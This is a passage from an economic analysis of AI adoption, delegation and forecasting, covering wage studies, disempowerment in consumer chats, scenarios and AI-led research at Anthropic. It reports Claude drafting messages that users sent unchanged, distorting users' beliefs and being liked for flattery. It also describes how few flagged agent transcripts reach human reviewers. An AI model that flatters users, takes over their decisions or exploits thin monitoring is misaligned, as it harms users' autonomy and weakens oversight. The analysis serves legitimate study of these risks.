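The evidence on pay is less settled. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high recorded use of Claude, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found changes in employment but not in base pay. The two results cover different groups, since the gap in the payroll data concerns only young workers. Apollo's estimate is largest for service workers, at 24.3%, but that figure probably rests on only a few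 occupations, because cooks, bartenders and many other service workers have no observed exposure.

Even a narrow fall in junior hiring could later affect human control. 冷眸 argues that searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in tables used to teach newcomers judgment. If AI does this work, firms may eventually have fewer people with the experience to check its output. Junior technical positions already make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and Wilmers and colleagues report that its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment in candidates.

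### What workplace measures miss

A survey would count Cigna's doctors as decision-makers, although they reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each rejected claim. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI would be better evidence of who decides.

The influence of AI advice on executives is even harder to measure. Suppose a chief executive asks AI which of three factories to close and follows its recommendation. Usage logs would show one short conversation, and a survey would record a few minutes of augmentation. The firm has not formally delegated anything, yet the recommendation may have determined what happens to 500 workers. Measures that count hours or tasks would give this conversation less weight than an afternoon of editing emails with AI.

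AI also influences people outside work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three dangers: that AI would distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions that should reflect their values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on the original gradual disempowerment thesis, also worked on this study.

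One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

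In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. A few users later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". There were signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI.

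The severe cases are so rare that small classification errors matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can still mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". Problems also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. It is unclear whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

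Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard, because people may like an assistant that flatters them or decides for them.

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to the larger thesis by arguing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their human members mostly pass on the AI's judgments, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still hold the jobs, and employment and the labour share might not change.

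But the study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A person can understand the world accurately and act on their own values without having any influence over their employer or government. The reverse is also possible, since someone who lets AI write every message to their partner can still have a secure job, a strong union and a vote.

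## How should the gap enter a forecast?

A forecast should break the gap between exposure and delegation into parts, because the parts close at different speeds and some may never close. A forecast will be too high if it treats an exposure score as the share of work that AI will soon take over, and too low if it extends today's low use in a straight line.

### Why small changes multiply

In the hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers, AI could speed up tasks that fill 80% of working hours, but it had taken over only 2.4% of those hours. Someone who read the exposure score as a forecast would overestimate delegation by a factor of more than 30 until the other steps changed.

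Those steps can change without any rise in exposure. Suppose four shares each grow by half: the share of exposed work for which firms permit AI, the share of permitted workers who use it, the share of their exposed work they use it for, and the share of that work that firms hand over to AI entirely.

today: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2.4%

later: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.375 ≈ 12%

The delegated share grows about fivefold because the four 50% increases multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). A forecaster who tracked only permission, which is roughly what employment-weighted firm surveys measure, would have expected a delegated share of 3.6%.

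A straight-line forecast also falls short. The table compares the same growth, spread evenly over four years, with a forecast that extends the first year's increase.

| Year | Growth in each of the four shares | Delegated share | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.4% | – |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 12.2% | 8.2% |

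Growth like this can't continue for long, because no share can exceed 100%. If permission and use both reached that limit and the other two shares grew by half, the delegated share would be about 40%, a little over three times higher.

The example also assumes that workers who get permission later are as likely to use AI as the first ones were. If only 30% of the newcomers used it, instead of 60%, wider permission alone would raise the delegated share to 3.0% rather than 3.6%.

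### Which frictions fade and which last?

How quickly each share can rise depends on what holds it back. Some frictions are delays, which shrink with time and effort. Others are thresholds, where people keep doing a task until AI becomes good enough or cheap enough, and then delegation rises quickly. Lasting limits cap delegation until a government or the public changes its mind.

| Friction | Likely class | Evidence that would change the class |
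|---|---|---|
| Learning | Delay | Experienced users stop finding new tasks for AI, which would suggest a lasting limit |
| Integration | Delay | Firms start delegating within weeks of a new agent's release, which would suggest a threshold |
| Reliability | Threshold | Firms relax their checks a little each year (a delay), or error rates stop falling while they are still too high (a lasting limit) |
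| Law | Lasting limit | Legislators permanently license AI to act alone, which would make the old rule look like a threshold |
| Preference for people | Lasting limit | Customers increasingly choose AI when a person costs the same, which would suggest a delay |

Reliability counts as a threshold because a small improvement can make delegating a task to AI cheaper than having a person do it. A forecaster can give each threshold a yearly chance of being crossed. At 20% a year, the chance of crossing it within four years is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If the task fills 10% of an occupation's hours, the expected share of hours that AI takes over is 5.9%. The actual share will probably be close to either 0 or 10%, so two scenarios with probabilities describe the forecast better than the average does.

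Coding may be a recent example of agents crossing a reliability threshold. According to Anthropic, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. The increase could also be delayed adoption as programmers learn to use agents. If agents crossed a reliability threshold, new and experienced users should have started delegating more at about the same time, soon after a better model appeared. If learning was the cause, each person's delegation should depend more on how long they have used agents.

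The law is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Utah suspended a licensing rule for one company through a single agreement, but rules can also become stricter after an accident.

There is even less evidence about whether customers prefer human workers. In slides published by the Bank of England, the economist Korinek lists "human touch" as a possible bottleneck in an economy where machines produce most things. Such a preference would protect work such as nursing or live music only while customers can tell the difference and afford it. It would give little protection to clerks whom customers never meet.

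### How good have earlier forecasts been?

Taken together, firms now forecast their own AI use fairly accurately. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, which summarises the agency's July 2026 paper, businesses' expectations were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. Accuracy varied greatly between industries.

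An error of 2 percentage points can be large when few firms use AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Less than 4% of firms used AI at the time, so an error of about half a percentage point meant that the forecast growth was almost twice the actual growth.

The latest data suggest that firms may now be underestimating how much they will use AI. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. By early November, 25% were using it.

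Accurate six-month forecasts don't show how to extend a trend for several years. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that adoption grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year before the Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025. Extending that trend for three more years gives an adoption rate of about 21% if it keeps rising by 3.9 points a year, but about 46% if it keeps growing by 68% a year.

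Forecasting what AI use will do to jobs is harder still. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, industries where more firms had adopted AI to automate labour between 2016 and 2018 did not later see a significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth. The AI of that period was much weaker, and industry data can hide changes within firms. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the forecasts of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who expect AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years. Employees expect a 0.5% rise.

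Estimates of what is feasible can mislead when people read them as forecasts. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs could be moved abroad, either then or within a decade or two. He rated occupations by how easily the work could be done from a distance, much as exposure researchers rate tasks, and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would move. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that a decade later, employment in most of the vulnerable jobs had grown healthily.

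Some work may still have moved abroad, because demand can grow enough to hide the loss. One case also can't establish a general rule, since machines did eventually replace AT&T's telephone operators.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have both overestimated and underestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the pace at first. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%.

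A panel of experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software tasks. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, its median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

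### How does adoption enter an economic model?

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat adoption and capability as separate inputs. Their model, published in September by the Anthropic Institute, turns assumptions about AI into paths for American growth, wages and jobs up to 2030. Five inputs describe AI:

- **Reach (m)** is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects.
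- **Diffusion (d)** is how often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks.
- **Gain (a)** is the increase in productivity each time they do, in logarithms.
- **The automation share** is the part of this use in which AI does the task outright.
- **The reinstatement ratio** is the number of new tasks for people per automated task.

Two further inputs set how easily displaced workers change occupation and how quickly growing occupations post vacancies. For small changes,

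share of all tasks done with AI = m × d

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share. Halving diffusion therefore reduces the gain exactly as much as halving AI's reach.

For mid-2026, the researchers set reach at 0.14, the average observed exposure across occupations. They set diffusion at 0.10, lower than the Census figures they started from, because firms that use AI use it for few tasks and not every time they do those tasks. Multiplying the two values gives an estimate that AI performs or assists with 1.4% of the economy's tasks.

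This starting point partly counts non-use twice, because observed exposure already reflects it and the model then multiplies it by diffusion. The researchers acknowledge that their figure for reach is conservative. But they base reach in 2030 on ratings of what AI could feasibly do, so some of the growth in the model comes from switching measures.

The table shows the three scenarios at the start of 2030. Cognitive jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices.

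| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
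| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the fall in the labour share in the extreme scenario follows from arithmetic. AI automates 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 27% of the tasks that people used to do, and no new tasks replace them. Reducing a labour share of 60% by 27% leaves about 44% (0.60 × 0.73). The model's result is slightly higher, mainly because the remaining human tasks become more expensive relative to the automated ones.

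Workers as a group earn about as much in this scenario as they would have without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. That is relative rather than absolute economic disempowerment. But wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 33.6% higher. The average wage also depends on how quickly investors can supply computers and other capital. If the supply responds a third as strongly as assumed, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher.

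The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they leave out politics and rapid progress in robotics, both of which matter for gradual disempowerment. The most useful result for a forecaster is that the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so stable employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

Diffusion does more than reach to separate the extreme scenario from the present. It grows sixfold by 2030, while reach grows about 3.6-fold. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults for their expectations. The median answers implied a reach of 44%, close to the extreme scenario, but diffusion of only 40% and an automation share of 47%. The resulting economy resembles the substantial scenario. Readers can test other combinations in the online tool Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

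### What do AI laboratories show?

AI companies face few of the frictions that slow AI adoption at other employers. Their staff build the tools and know them well, most of their work is already done on computers, automated tests can check much of it, and no licensing board requires that a person write the code.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work,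 but ran none of it fully autonomously.

People read few transcripts when supervising agents at this scale. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers. Another system blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' actions.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If Claude already did almost enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement would have moved them all past the threshold at once. Claude also rated its own company's use of Claude, so errors in its judgment could affect the whole index.

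More delegation doesn't raise research output in proportion. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone probably made researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

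Anthropic's case generalises best to other software companies, which can buy similar agents and test their results similarly. It is also evidence that learning and integration don't have to take the decades they took with electric motors. But a hospital that learned and integrated just as quickly would still face prescribing rules, liability and results that no automated test can check. A forecaster should therefore treat Anthropic as an example of how fast delegation can spread when most frictions are absent, and estimate separately how many of those frictions other employers can remove.

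### Why do AI timelines differ by two decades?

Delegation inside laboratories is also central to the shortest forecasts of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

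The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. For superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, the median is 2047. To count as artificial general intelligence, a system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation.

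The two groups disagree mainly about capability rather than diffusion, because neither milestone requires employers to use the AI. The panel's definition allows the system to cost five times as much as human labour, a price at which few firms would delegate work to it. The AI does have to be commercially available, and the panel has to recognise it, but those delays are unlikely to explain a 20-year disagreement. The panel's standard is also lower in one respect, because the AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts.

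Some of the gap comes from new evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. Their November revision relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The panel had answered about six months before this assessment appeared.

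That evidence is important but imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

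Diffusion within a few laboratories can affect how soon more capable AI arrives, even if hospitals and shops change slowly. Diffusion across the rest of the economy then determines how much work that AI takes over. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, two forecasters could agree that AI will reach half of all tasks by 2030, but one could expect it to perform or assist with 10% of all tasks (at 20% diffusion) and the other 30% (at 60%).

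In the expert panel's first report, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. So even a group with long capability timelines expected use to grow quickly. Experts also disagree openly about diffusion. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts the rapid diffusion and the 50% economic growth in 2032 described in a plan by the AI Futures Project.

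### Which indicators should change a forecast?

A few indicators can show whether delegation is catching up with exposure. The trigger values below are rough judgments, not model estimates.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Expect faster delegation if | Expect slower delegation if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in three or fewer business functions | 57% of AI users | It falls below 40% | It stays above 55% until 2028 |
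| Firms that have replaced a task with AI | 10% of AI users | It passes 20% | It stays near 10% while adoption grows |
| AI-led work at software companies | 26% of research and development at Anthropic | Ordinary software firms reach 25% by 2028 | Anthropic's share stalls, or other firms stay below 5% |
| Legal permission to act alone | A doctor still approves each refill in Utah | A state permanently allows AI to renew prescriptions alone | Utah's pilot ends in Phase One |
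| AI companies' revenue | Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July 2026 | It keeps growing much faster than the number of users | It grows no faster than the number of users |
| US labour share | About 60% | It falls below 58% before 2030 without a recession | It is still above 59% in 2030 |

For forecasting job cuts, the number of business functions that use AI is a better guide than the headline adoption rate, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* linked job cuts to broad use across functions but not to workers' own use of AI.

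Revenue can indicate how intensively customers use AI. Willison (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, an increase of 38%. The Census adoption rate took almost 11 months to grow by about as much. Revenue can also rise because of higher prices, foreign customers or users who switch from a competitor. Switching between the two largest American developers can't explain all of Anthropic's increase, since OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly.

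The labour share will probably change last. The trigger of 58% is roughly midway between the modest and substantial scenarios for 2030, but the share could fall for reasons other than AI. A fall should change a forecast much more if firms have also started replacing more tasks with AI.

Official data may improve. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes broad agreement that better measurement is needed, and two bills in Congress would combine the federal work in one research hub. Forecasters of gradual disempowerment would benefit most from an added question about how often staff review and overrule AI's decisions, which firms could answer from their own records.
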